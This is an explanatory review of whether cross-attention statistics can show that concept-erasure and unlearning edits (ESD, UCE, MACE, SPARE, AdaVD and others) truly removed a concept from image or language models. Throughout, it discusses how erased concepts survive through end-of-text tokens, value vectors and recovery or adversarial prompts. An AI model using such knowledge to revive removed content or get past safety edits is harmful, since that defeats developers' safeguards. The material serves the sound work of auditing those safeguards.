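# Can attention statistics show that a safety edit removed a concept from a model?

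## What are attention statistics, and what would it mean to remove a concept?

Concept erasure means editing a trained image-generating model so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as nudity, a living artist's style or a celebrity's face. The corresponding edit to a language model is usually called unlearning, and it targets knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. Developers use these edits because retraining on filtered data is very expensive, and anyone who downloads an open model can switch off a filter added on top of it.

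It is harder to tell whether an edit removed a concept than to make the edit. If someone prompts the edited model for the concept and it doesn't appear in the picture, the model may still hold it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, point out that a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, produces a coherent picture even from a random string of letters. A bland landscape in place of a Van Gogh is therefore equally consistent with a model that has lost his style and one that still holds it but avoids producing it. So some researchers look inside the model, including at its attention, which is how much weight each part of the image gives to each word of the prompt. An attention statistic is any number computed from those weights.

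### How attention works

The standard form of attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. A layer of the network holds one vector per position, where a position may be a token (a word or a piece of one) or a small patch of an image. Attention is the step in which positions pass information to one another:

1. Learned matrices turn the vectors into queries, keys and values. A position $i$ that receives information has a query $q_i$; a position $j$ that supplies it has a key $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$.
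2. The layer takes the dot product of $q_i$ with every key and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key. The higher the result, the better the match.
3. A function called softmax turns the results for position $i$ into positive numbers that add up to 1. These are the attention weights, $M_{ij}$.
4. The layer multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds them up. The sum is what position $i$ receives.

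In matrix form, with the queries, keys and values stacked into $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Everything to the left of $V$ is the attention map. It determines how much weight each token gets, but not what the token contributes, because the value vectors come from a separate matrix. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) used this separation to edit images in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*. They generated a picture of a lemon cake, stored its attention maps, and reused them to generate a second picture from a prompt that named another kind of cake. The second picture kept the layout of the first but took its content from the new prompt, which shows that the same map can accompany different content.

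The weights for a position also have to add up to 1, so if an edit lowers the weight on the word "nude", the total weight on the prompt's other tokens rises.

A layer usually runs several copies of this calculation, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, so each layer produced eight maps.

### Where attention sits in image and language models

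*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, the open image model used to develop most of the edits below. Generation starts from random noise in a compressed version of the image. A network called a U-Net predicts the noise, and a sampler subtracts part of it. This repeats, often 50 times, and then a decoder turns the result into pixels. At each step the U-Net usually makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them so that the picture follows the prompt more closely.

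The prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention. A text encoder makes a vector for each token. These vectors supply the keys and values, and the partly denoised image supplies the queries. $M_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$ at image position $i$, and the weights for one token across all positions form that token's attention map. In an unedited model, these maps tend to match the content of the image, so the word "bear" gets weight at the pixels that show a bear.

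The U-Net also uses self-attention, which runs between positions in the image and doesn't directly involve the prompt. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) generated two similar pictures of a car, only one of them from a prompt containing the word "car". The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word, but self-attention contributed to the car's features in both pictures. This is one pair of images and one block of the network, so it doesn't establish how general the effect is, but it shows that self-attention can hold information about a concept that no map of the word "car" covers.

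A language model that generates text uses only self-attention. Each token places weight on itself and the tokens before it, and a mask sets the weight on later tokens to zero. "Attention to the concept" here means the weight that later positions place on the token that names the concept. The last position matters most because the model predicts the next word from it. Many vision-language models add image patches to the same sequence as extra tokens, so self-attention also links words to the image.

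### The statistics and how researchers average them

Take a single head in a single cross-attention layer at one denoising step, with $N$ image positions and $L$ tokens, and let $S$ be the tokens that name the concept. The simplest statistic is the share of attention on the target:

$$s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in S}M_{ij}$$

Entropy measures how evenly a position divides its weight among the tokens:

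$$H_i=-\sum_{j=1}^{L}M_{ij}\log M_{ij}$$

It is 0 when one token takes everything and $\log L$ when all tokens get the same.

For spatial spread, first rescale the map of target token $j$ so that it adds up to 1 over the image, $p_i=M_{ij}/\sum_{n}M_{nj}$. With $x_i$ for the coordinates of position $i$ and $\mu=\sum_i p_i x_i$ for the centre of the map,

$$\sigma^2=\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\,\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2$$

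The number is small when attention is concentrated in one compact region and grows as attention spreads across the image. One can also compute the entropy of $p$, which measures how scattered attention is over the image rather than over the words, so the term "attention entropy" alone is ambiguous.

Finally, the distance between the original model's map $M$ and the edited model's map $M'$ is

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(M_{ij}-M'_{ij}\right)^2}$$

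Image-editing tools already use comparisons of this kind. *Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation* (2023), for example, stores the original picture's cross-attention maps at every step and steers the new image's maps towards them. To test a safety edit, both models need the same prompt and the same starting noise, since different noise alone gives a very different picture. Even with both matched, the models work on different half-finished images after the first step, so $D$ mixes the edit's effect on attention with the effect of the images being different. Feeding both models the same half-finished image avoids this.

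The same edit can change one of these numbers and not another. Suppose an edit cuts the weight on "nude" to a tenth of its former value at every image position. The share falls tenfold, but the spread stays the same because the rescaling cancels the fall.

In practice, generating an image produces one map for every head, layer and step, thousands in all, so researchers have to summarise them. The best-known method is DAAM, introduced by Tang, Liu and colleagues in *What the DAAM* (2022). It enlarges every map of a word to the size of the image and sums them over all heads, layers and denoising steps. Tang and colleagues tested it by outlining by hand the objects in two sets of 100 generated images and comparing the outlines with the DAAM maps of the matching nouns. On the set with realistic prompts, and for common object classes, the overlap (shared area divided by combined area) reached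 64.8 per cent, against 20.4 per cent for a mask that covers the whole image. That is decent evidence that the maps locate objects in an unedited model. But to get a yes-or-no mask, DAAM keeps the pixels above a set fraction of the map's own maximum, so a uniform tenfold fall in the map's values would leave the mask unchanged. A heat map whose colours run from its own minimum to its own maximum would also look the same after such a fall.

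Methods differ in what they average. *Tuning-Free Image Editing with Fidelity and Editability via Unified Latent Diffusion Model* (2025) averages only the target token's maps on a 16 × 16 grid, and *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) follows a token's attention step by step. Hertz and colleagues averaged only for display and kept the heads separate in their method. The choice matters for an audit because averaging can hide a head that still attends to the word. If seven heads out of eight give a word no weight and the eighth gives it 0.8, the average is only 0.1. Averaging over steps also hides differences, because the early steps fix the layout of the picture and later steps add details such as whose face it is.

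### The edits

A handful of methods recur throughout the literature.

- ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, trains a copy of the model to predict noise as if the prompt had asked for the opposite of the concept. With $\epsilon^*$ for the frozen original's prediction, $x_t$ for the half-finished image at step $t$, $c$ for the concept's name and $\eta$ for the strength of the push, the copy learns to output $\epsilon^*(x_t,t)-\eta\,[\epsilon^*(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon^*(x_t,t)]$. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers; ESD-u trains the other weights of the U-Net.
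- UCE, from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, needs no training. It solves an equation for new key and value matrices that treat the concept's name as if it were a harmless substitute, such as "art" for an artist's name.
- RECE, from Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, applies UCE, calculates which text vector would now bring the concept back, erases that vector as well, and repeats. The whole process takes about three seconds.
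- MACE, from Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, first edits the key and value matrices so that neighbouring words stop carrying traces of the concept. It then trains a small add-on for each concept that shrinks the attention maps of the concept's own tokens.
- Gradient ascent runs training backwards: it adjusts the weights to make images of the concept less likely instead of more.
- STEREO searches for text vectors that still evoke the concept and then, as *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) describes it, suppresses the whole subspace that those vectors span.
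- Unlearning in language models commonly means further training that makes the model worse on a set of texts to forget, with a second term that protects its performance on everything else. Some versions scramble the internal activations that the forbidden texts produce.

What an edit does to the attention map depends heavily on which weights it changes. The UCE case is instructive. Write $W$ for a new key or value matrix, $W^{\text{old}}$ for the original one, $E$ for the concepts to erase, each with a substitute $c^*$, and $P$ for the concepts to preserve. UCE picks the $W$ that minimises

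$$\sum_{c\in E}\lVert Wc-W^{\text{old}}c^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c\in P}\lVert Wc-W^{\text{old}}c\rVert^2$$

If the fit is perfect, the key of "Van Gogh" becomes the old key of "art". Given the same image features, the artist's name then receives the attention that "art" would have received in its place, and it contributes the value of "art". The objective does not train the model to make the attention map fainter. ESD-u doesn't change the cross-attention matrices, so the word keeps its old keys, and its map can change only if the image features used to compute the queries change. MACE does train the model to make the map faint, so a faint map shows that the training met its objective but adds little independent evidence about whether the concept was removed.

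### Four things that "removed" might mean

Papers use "erased", "removed" and "forgotten" fairly loosely. At least four different claims can stand behind the words, and they ask for more and more:

1. The output is suppressed. Ordinary prompts no longer produce the concept.
2. The link from word to concept is cut. The name no longer leads to the concept inside the model, whatever else might.
3. Nobody can read the concept from the model's activations. A probe, meaning a small classifier that a researcher trains on those activations, does no better than guessing.
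4. The edited model matches one that never learned the concept. It is no better at producing it or representing it.

The ladder has exceptions. Cutting the link from the word "nudity" does not suppress nudity in prompts that only imply it, so the ESD paper recommends ESD-u for nudity and keeps ESD-x for named styles. Near the top, a probe might recognise Van Gogh in the activations of a model that never saw one of his paintings, because the model learned similar brushwork and colour from other painters. A fair probing test therefore compares the edited model with a model that never learned the concept, rather than requiring the probe to do no better than chance. A particular probe might also miss a concept that a little retraining would bring back, much faster than the model would learn a new one. The activations would then pass that probe, but the model would still fail the comparison with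 one that never learned the concept.

Saying that a concept was "truly removed" makes the last claim on the list. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between avoidance, where the model steers away from a concept it still holds, and destruction, where the underlying knowledge is gone. Their ideal is a model that does not generate the concept "under any circumstances" and retains no knowledge of it. I think even they would have to agree that this is too strict if taken literally. A user can teach Stable Diffusion a new subject from a handful of images, so even a model that had never learned the concept could be taught to generate it and would fail the standard. A fairer standard is to compare the edited model with one that never learned the concept.

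Some developers of erasure methods promise less than that. The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes concept erasure as suppressing what a model can generate. It reserves "never learned" behaviour for machine unlearning in the older sense, which undoes the influence of particular training data. The ESD paper makes a similar distinction, but it also says that the method removes concepts "permanently" and takes them out of the model's parameters. A reader could easily mistake evidence for a weaker claim as support for the strongest one.

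Cross-attention statistics measure the weight that image positions give to a word, so they provide the most direct evidence about the link from the word to the concept. Conclusions about the activations as a whole, or about what the model would be like if it had never learned the concept, need further argument.

The strongest claim is also hard to test, because the test requires a model that never learned the concept. For nudity, the closest is Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers trained on data filtered for explicit images. The training took about 150,000 GPU-hours. When Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues ran 4,703 risky prompts through it, a nudity detector still flagged 417 images, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

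## What have researchers read from attention maps after an edit?

Researchers who study concept erasure often publish heat maps of the target word from before and after the edit, and treat the difference as showing what the edit did inside the model. Many of these maps are made with DAAM or a similar averaging method. How much a before-and-after pair can prove depends partly on the cases in which researchers have tested such maps.

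### What the tests of DAAM covered

Tang and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a picture each word influences. Altering the prompt slightly and seeing which pixels change would test this directly, but in pilot runs even minor alterations produced a very different picture. Methods that trace influence through gradients needed far too much computation. The team instead used attention weights, which the model computes anyway. A DAAM map therefore shows where a word received weight, but not what the picture would have lost without the word.

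Their outlining test covered only nouns whose objects were in the picture, so the score measures how well a map finds an object that is there. After a successful erasure the object is missing, and the test contains no such cases. The maps are also less specific than one might expect from the score, since the maps for two unrelated words in the same prompt overlap by 47.5 per cent on average.

Tang and colleagues also asked people to rate the maps, because words such as "running" and "blue" have no outline to compare a map against. Three raters judged each of 2,800 word-picture pairs on a five-point scale, and the maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good". These ratings measure whether a map looks right, which matches the stated aim of showing "plausibility". A plausible map can still be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect what caused the picture.

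One of their results suggests that map statistics are informative. They generated 1,000 pictures from prompts for two objects, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", and measured how far the two words' maps overlapped. Both objects appeared in 72 to 78 per cent of the pictures with small overlap, but in only 10 to 36 per cent of those with large overlap. However, the model was unedited, and the maps predicted something visible in the pictures. A researcher auditing an edit needs more evidence than that, because they must find out whether the model retains a concept that its pictures no longer show.

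### Overwriting "gas pump" with "truck"

*SPARE* (Mola, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim from an attention map. It erases a concept by overwriting it with another. The method freezes the original weights and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adds a correction to them. To overwrite "gas pump" with "garbage truck", for example, it trains the adapted model to predict the same noise for the prompt "gas pump" as the frozen model predicts for "garbage truck". A second training term keeps the adapted model's predictions for other concepts from changing.

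They took the cross-attention maps for "gas pump" from the U-Net's five cross-attention layers at 16 × 16 resolution and averaged them over layers, heads and denoising steps. The phrase's attention fell on the gas pump in the original model and on the truck after training. They conclude that the method "successfully rewrites the semantic mapping in the model's weights" rather than merely suppressing the concept.

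Most of this evidence adds little to what the generated images already show. After 350 training steps with "truck" as the replacement, a classifier no longer recognised a gas pump in any of the sampled images. The attention for "gas pump" could hardly fall on a gas pump in an image that doesn't contain one. The comparison also relies on example images and reports no measurement.

Mola and colleagues report that the two models' maps already differ at the first denoising step, when the image is still pure noise. If both runs started from the same noise, the image can't explain the difference, so the edit must have changed how the model processes the word. This is good evidence that the link from the word to the concept has changed, but it isn't evidence against suppression. A model that can still draw gas pumps, but now processes the phrase "gas pump" as "garbage truck", would produce the same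 map.

The method's design guarantees that such a model exists. Anyone who has the adapter can switch it off and restore the original behaviour, which Mola and colleagues promote as a convenience for production use. They also disable the adapter during training when they need the original model's prediction. The frozen weights therefore still contain the knowledge of gas pumps while the map shows attention on a truck. If a developer merged the adapter into the weights and released only the result, users couldn't switch it off. It is an open question whether the merged model could still draw a gas pump, and we can't answer it from the map, since merging changes neither the calculation nor the map. Mola and colleagues list "knowledge revival" and adversarial attacks among the things they have yet to test.

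Elsewhere in the same paper, Mola and colleagues tried to find the denoising steps at which two concepts diverge by comparing the attention maps from the two prompts. They call this ineffective because the subject tends to be in the centre of the picture whatever it is, so the maps looked too similar. If maps for different concepts can be that hard to tell apart, a shift in a map is weak evidence of which concept the model is representing.

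When Mola and colleagues overwrote "gas pump" with "chain saw" instead of "truck", 42 per cent of the images still showed a gas pump after 500 training steps. They could have run a more demanding test by checking whether attention maps from this incomplete edit distinguish the images where it worked from those where it failed, and whether they do so earlier or better than the classifier.

### Scattered attention as a sign of failure

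Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car". They ran these prompts through Stable Diffusion before and after applying each of six erasure methods: UCE, RECE, MACE, ESD, SPM (which trains small adapters) and AdvUnlearn (which trains the model against adversarial prompts). The original and edited models used the same random seeds, and each produced four images per prompt.

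The main measure is target accuracy, which is how often an image classifier or a question-answering model still detects the erased object, averaged over the object's name and all its variants. When CLIP was the classifier, the original model scored 92.7 per cent, and the models edited with the six methods scored between 23.1 per cent (RECE) and 34.4 per cent (SPM). The object was still recognisable in these images mostly because prompts like "red bird" continued to produce birds after "bird" alone had stopped doing so.

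They then plotted target accuracy against "normalized attention spread", a measure of how widely the target word's attention scatters over the image. They report a strong positive correlation. Methods that failed more often had more scattered attention, and RECE had the lowest target accuracy and the least scatter. In example maps for "horse", "couch" and "teddy bear", attention was scattered where the object survived the edit and compact where it was gone.

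The plot is weak evidence. It appears to contain one point per method, and the paper gives neither a correlation coefficient nor a formula for the spread. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The points also aren't independent, because Gong and colleagues built RECE by starting from a UCE edit and repeating it. And a trend across methods need not hold within any one of them. Attention could be more scattered on average under UCE than under RECE, even if it were equally scattered in the images where UCE failed and those where it succeeded.

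The unedited model is a bigger problem for using attention spread as a test. Saha and colleagues note that it has high target accuracy and low spread. Low spread therefore occurs both in a model that draws horses on request and in one that has stopped drawing them, so an auditor who measured only spread couldn't tell the two apart.

Even a perfect correlation would only relate attention to what a classifier can already find in the pictures, because target accuracy is measured on the output. The plot doesn't show whether RECE's erased objects return under a recovery test, which is an attempt to bring a suppressed concept back.

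### Why "wooden" moved from the bench to the bird

Saha and colleagues also used attention maps to explain a side effect they call attribute leakage. They prompted for two objects, one with an attribute, and erased the object that had it. The attribute then often appeared on the other object. CLIP detected the attribute on the wrong object in 35.0 per cent of images from the original model. After erasure, the figure rose to between 52.1 per cent (UCE) and 61.1 per cent (SPM).

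In an example from Saha and colleagues, the edit erases "bench" from a prompt that also asks for a bird, and the model draws a bird made of wood. The attention map for "wooden" covers the bench before the edit and the bird after it. They say the edit wrongly transfers attention from the bench to the bird.

The figures establish the leakage without any map, and the map is a doubtful explanation of it. *Attention Frequency Modulation* (2026) stresses that attention weights add up to 1 separately at each image position. The weight that "wooden" loses at the bench therefore need not reappear at the bird. A bird with wood grain might attract attention to "wooden" because it already looks wooden, or the attention might have made it look wooden. Probably both happen, since the map at one denoising step shapes the image that produces the map at the next.

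In unedited models, adjectives also affect objects they don't describe. Tang and colleagues found that in a prompt for a rusty shovel in a clean shed, attention for "rusty" extended far beyond the shovel, and changing the adjective also changed the shed. An edit that deletes the bench may only make this tendency more visible. But the absence of the original object can't be the whole explanation, because in one example from Saha and colleagues, the erasure of "couch" failed and the couch stayed in the picture, yet "large" still moved to a doughnut.

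### The opposite reading of scattered attention

Bui, Doan and colleagues (2024) took scattered attention as a sign that their erasure was working, rather than as a problem. In *Hiding and Recovering Knowledge in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Learnable Prompts*, they found that the maps for "cassette player" became scattered after they had hidden that concept.

This is what one would expect from the behaviour of ordinary models. When a prompt mentions a cat but the picture has none, the map for "cat" has no clear highlight, according to *D-Fusion* (2025), a paper on training image models to follow their prompts. Saha and colleagues start from the same observation about unedited models and call their own finding "counterintuitive". They cite *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem* (2024) for the observation, though that paper is mainly about how one object's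 map can crowd out another's. It also counts wider coverage for every object as a benefit of reducing the overlap, which fits poorly with the idea that a healthy map is compact.

Several differences between the studies might explain the conflict.

One possible explanation is the replacement concept. An edit that turns gas pumps into trucks gives the old word a definite object to attach to, so its attention map can stay compact. An edit that steers the concept towards a neutral prompt such as "a photo" may leave no particular object, in which case attention has no single region to concentrate on. If so, compactness depends on what the model draws instead and is weak evidence of how thoroughly the edit worked.

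Rescaling alone could also produce the conflict. A rescaled map stays as compact as before if all the weights fall by the same proportion, but not if they fall unevenly. Suppose an object covers 16 of the 256 positions in a 16 × 16 map, and the word has a weight of 0.5 at each of those positions and 0.01 everywhere else. About 77 per cent of the word's total attention then lies on the object. If an edit lowers the weights on the object to 0.01 and leaves the others unchanged, that share falls to about 6 per cent, and the rescaled map looks completely scattered.

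In MACE, Lu and colleagues train the model to lower the target word's attention inside a mask of the object, where that attention peaks, so the training alone could scatter the word's attention map.

Averaging across attention heads may matter too. Bui and colleagues display the eight heads separately, while many other papers merge them. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) reports that different heads respond most strongly to different visual concepts. The prompts also differ. In "a small red wooden car", several words refer to the same object, whereas the prompt "cassette player" only names the object.

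No study has varied these factors one at a time, so the cause of the conflict remains unknown. The replacement and the rescaling seem the most likely causes, because either could reverse the result without changing how much of the concept remains in the model. Chance is also a serious possibility, because one result rests on six points and the other on a single hidden object.

Researchers have interpreted almost every attention pattern as favourable. Mola and colleagues count attention that moves to the replacement as success, Saha and colleagues count compact attention, and Bui and colleagues count scattered attention. *SIEVE* (2026), which edits a vision-language model, treats nearly unchanged attention as a sign that the edit stayed local. These interpretations don't strictly contradict one another, since the edits and models differ. But a map can hardly disprove a researcher's claim if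 the researcher decides what the map means only after seeing it.

A fixed prediction would help, and a model that never learned the concept is the natural source for one. Such a model might process "horse" as little more than a string of letters, and there is no obvious reason for its attention to gather in one compact region. If so, the low spread that Saha and colleagues treat as ideal would be evidence against removal in the strongest sense. None of these comparisons includes such a model, so this is still a guess.

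Some methods train the model to reduce its attention to the unwanted concept. *Forget-Me-Not* (2023) minimises the concept's attention maps in every cross-attention layer. In the benchmark results that Mola and colleagues list, a classifier failed to recognise the erased object in only 45.6 per cent of Forget-Me-Not's images, compared with 92.2 per cent for ESD, which doesn't train on attention maps. The benchmark doesn't report how faint the maps became, so it isn't a clean test of low attention, but the results give little support to the idea that reducing attention to a concept is the same as removing it.

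### Attention maps follow the picture

A deeper problem with all the before-and-after comparisons is that the attention map changes whenever the image does, because the queries come from the half-finished image, as Hertz and colleagues explain.

Write $M_\theta(z)$ for the map that a model with weights $\theta$ produces on a half-finished image $z$. Let $\theta'$ be the edited weights and $z'$ the image that the edited model has produced by the same step. The difference between the two published maps then splits into two parts:

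$$M_{\theta'}(z')-M_\theta(z)=\big[M_{\theta'}(z)-M_\theta(z)\big]+\big[M_{\theta'}(z')-M_{\theta'}(z)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the edit on attention when the image is held fixed. The second is the effect of a different image. Comparing finished generations measures only the sum of the two. The early maps from Mola and colleagues come close to isolating the first bracket, so they are more persuasive than the averages over all steps.

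The second bracket can be large. *AdaEraser* (2026) removes objects from existing pictures without any training, so the model's weights, and whatever they encode about the object, stay unchanged. Its self-attention maps for the object's region still become substantially different from those of the original picture as the object disappears. The two sets of maps look much alike early in the process, when they mostly reflect coarse outlines, and differ more later, when they reflect the changed content.

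*Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses attention to explain why a concept remained. The researchers wrote prompts that said "Please forget anything about" a concept and then asked for a picture of it. Stable Diffusion still drew the concept, and the share of attention on its name, averaged over all denoising steps, fell by only about 0.004 on average. The persistent attention may explain the failure, as the researchers suggest, but the pictures' average CLIP similarity to the concept also fell by only 0.0006, and nearly identical pictures would give similar maps whatever the cause.

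In their experiment, words of the instruction, such as "forget", received a noticeable share of attention but had almost no effect on what the model drew, so a word can receive attention without much influence on the image.

How an edit affects the attention maps depends on which weights it changes. *SPEED* (2025) reports that changing only the value matrices is enough to erase a concept, and Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, also edit only the values. Such an edit changes what a word contributes but leaves alone the query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights. If the original and edited models start from the same noise, their first cross-attention layers produce identical maps. The maps diverge only afterwards, as the altered values change the image and the image changes the queries. The edit can therefore succeed even though every change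 in the maps is a by-product of the changing image. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) edits only the key matrices, so its maps can change from the first layer on while each word keeps its original value. Because edits with the same visible result can change the maps in quite different ways, an auditor who doesn't know which matrices the developer edited can't say what changes would be normal.

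An attention map is useful in an audit only if it predicts something the generated image doesn't already show, such as whether the concept will return under a different prompt. Neither Mola and colleagues nor Saha and colleagues tested whether attention maps can predict this.

Attention maps usually follow the picture, but they don't in Saha and colleagues' examples of failed erasure. A couch is plainly visible, yet the attention for "couch" is scattered over the background instead of concentrated on the couch. A likely explanation is that the edit weakened the match between the word and the couch's features, while the model produced the couch by some other route. If so, the map reveals something the picture alone would not, which is that a model can draw an erased object even when attention to its name is weak where the object appears.

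## Can a concept get through when attention to its word is low?

The attention mechanism allows a couch to appear where the word "couch" gets little attention. The map for "couch" shows only that token's weights, but the concept can get through by way of the value vectors or other tokens.

### A worked example

Suppose we knew a direction $u$ in the space of value vectors that stood for "cat", so that $c_j=u\cdot v_j$ measured how much cat content token $j$ carries. Attention only multiplies and adds, so the cat content that reaches image position $i$ is

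$$u\cdot\sum_j M_{ij}v_j=\sum_j M_{ij}c_j$$

Now take an invented prompt with three tokens: "a", "cat" and the end-of-text marker that a text encoder adds after the last word.

| Case | Weights on "a", "cat", end-of-text | Cat content of each | Cat content received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0, 2, 2 | 1.6 |
| Edit that moves attention | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0, 2, 2 | 1.6 |
| Edit that deletes content | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

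The edit that moves attention cuts the weight on "cat" by 80 per cent, but the image position receives as much cat content as before because the end-of-text token supplies the rest. The edit that deletes content removes all the cat content but leaves the attention map unchanged. An auditor who relied on the map for "cat" would misjudge both edits.

This result depends on my assumption that the end-of-text token carries as much cat content as the word does. If it carried none, the first edit would have cut the content received from 1.0 to 0.2, and the map would have reflected that drop accurately. So we need to know which tokens carry the content in real models.

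### How a word's meaning spreads to other tokens

In Stable Diffusion, the prompt passes through CLIP's text encoder before it reaches the U-Net, and each token takes in information from the tokens before it but not from those after it. In "a cat on a sofa", the vector for "sofa" can therefore hold information about the cat, and the end-of-text vector can hold information about the whole prompt. Stable Diffusion also pads every prompt to 77 tokens, and early versions do this by repeating the end-of-text token. The prompt "a cat" is then followed by more than 70 tokens that may all carry information about the cat.

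Lu and colleagues, who developed MACE, replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector of the last end-of-text token, and the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore starts with the neighbouring words. To erase "airplane", it takes prompts that contain the word, substitutes "sky", and records the keys and values of the surrounding words in the altered prompts. It then solves for new matrices that give those words the same keys and values when "airplane" is present. An edit that changed only how the model processes "airplane" itself would leave traces of the concept in the vectors of the surrounding words.

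In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5 over a large set of prompts. They replaced the vectors of all the words with zeros and kept the end-of-text tokens. The average CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell only from 0.311 to 0.300. When they kept the words and zeroed the end-of-text tokens instead, it fell to 0.241. On a stricter measure, in which a question-answering model checks the details, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.75 without the words and to 0.54 without the end-of-text tokens. So the words add something, but most of the prompt's meaning gets through without them.

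Yi and colleagues also swapped the end-of-text tokens between the prompts in 3,000 pairs, so that the words "a blue bird", for example, came with the end-of-text tokens of "a brown chair". The pictures matched the prompt that supplied the end-of-text tokens better than the one that supplied the words (0.276 against 0.236), although colours and textures from the words often remained. The end-of-text tokens had more influence partly because there were more of them. When the researchers repeated the words, which left room for fewer end-of-text tokens, the pictures matched the words more closely.

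In later models, the end-of-text token alone can be enough to convey a prompt. *Padding Tone* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 2 had a CLIP score of 0.31 with every other token blanked out, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt. For Stable Diffusion XL, the scores were 0.30 and 0.34. The padding after the end-of-text token carried almost no meaning in these two models. But padding did carry meaning in models whose developers had trained the text encoder along with the image generator, and in one of them the padding alone produced pictures that matched the prompt better than the words alone did.

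An auditor could add the end-of-text tokens to the set of target tokens. But those tokens carry the whole prompt, so in "a cat on a sofa" attention to them includes attention to the sofa. *STEDiff* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the padded end-of-text vectors are too entangled for anyone to manipulate a single concept in them in isolation. Including these tokens captures content that a map of "cat" alone misses, but the auditor can no longer tell which concept the image is drawing on.

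### Tokens that absorb attention

Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive far more attention than their meaning would justify. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the main sink is the marker that opens every prompt. It comes before all the words, so the encoder can't put any information about the prompt into it. When Yi and colleagues filled all 77 positions with copies of its vector, the pictures had nothing to do with the prompt. Yet in ordinary use, this marker receives more than 90 per cent of the cross-attention.

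With a sink that large, the share on any word is hard to interpret. Suppose the start marker has a weight of 0.90, "cat" has 0.04 and the remaining tokens have 0.06 between them. If an edit raises the marker to 0.95 without changing the ratio of "cat" to the remaining tokens, "cat" drops to 0.02, half its earlier share. If the marker is left out of the calculation, "cat" has 40 per cent of the total both before and after, but this hides the fact that the words together now contribute half as much to the image. It's safer to report the share both with and without the marker.

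Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested whether the tokens that attract the most attention matter to the picture in Stable Diffusion 3. At every denoising step, they found the position that received the most attention in each head of a middle layer and forced its weight to practically zero. Over 553 prompts, the match between picture and text changed by −0.0005, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.0017 to +0.0007. Masking these positions in three layers made no significant difference either. They conclude that the amount of attention a token receives doesn't reliably predict whether the model needs it to follow the prompt.

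Masking the sinks did change the images, about six times as much as masking random positions, but an image can change without matching the prompt any less. Wu and Summa didn't identify which tokens they had masked. Some may have been meaningful words whose content the model could get elsewhere, as in the first edit of the worked example, where a layer can't give weight to one position and softmax gives that weight to the others.

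### Erasing the content and leaving the weights alone

The second edit in the worked example also has a real counterpart. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, introduced AdaVD, which erases a concept by changing only the value vectors. Write $v_t$ for the value vector of the target concept in a given layer and $v_j$ for the value vector of token $j$ in the user's prompt. AdaVD subtracts the part of $v_j$ that points along $v_t$:

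$$v_j'=v_j-\delta\,\frac{v_t\cdot v_j}{v_t\cdot v_t}\,v_t$$

With $\delta=1$ this is an exact projection, which leaves the new vector with no component in the target's direction. In practice $\delta$ depends on the angle between the two vectors and is close to zero for unrelated tokens, so a prompt about a teddy bear loses little when the target is Snoopy. The layer then multiplies the new values by its usual attention map. AdaVD applies the formula at every position except the start marker, including the end-of-text positions, so it also acts on content that has spread beyond the concept's word.

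For Snoopy, the CLIP score fell from 28.5 to 20.3 (on a scale 100 times that of Yi and colleagues), slightly below the 20.8 that MACE reached by suppressing attention. The erasure therefore does not require reducing attention, and any later shift in the attention maps is a by-product, as with other edits that change only the values. *SIEVE* reports nearly unchanged maps, which are also compatible with a large change in content.

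Yi and colleagues compared weights and content more directly. They repeated their exchange of end-of-text tokens, but exchanged only the keys, which affect the weights, or only the values, which supply the content.

| What came from prompt B | Match with prompt A | Match with prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 0.313 | 0.188 |
| Values only | 0.254 | 0.263 |
| Both | 0.236 | 0.276 |

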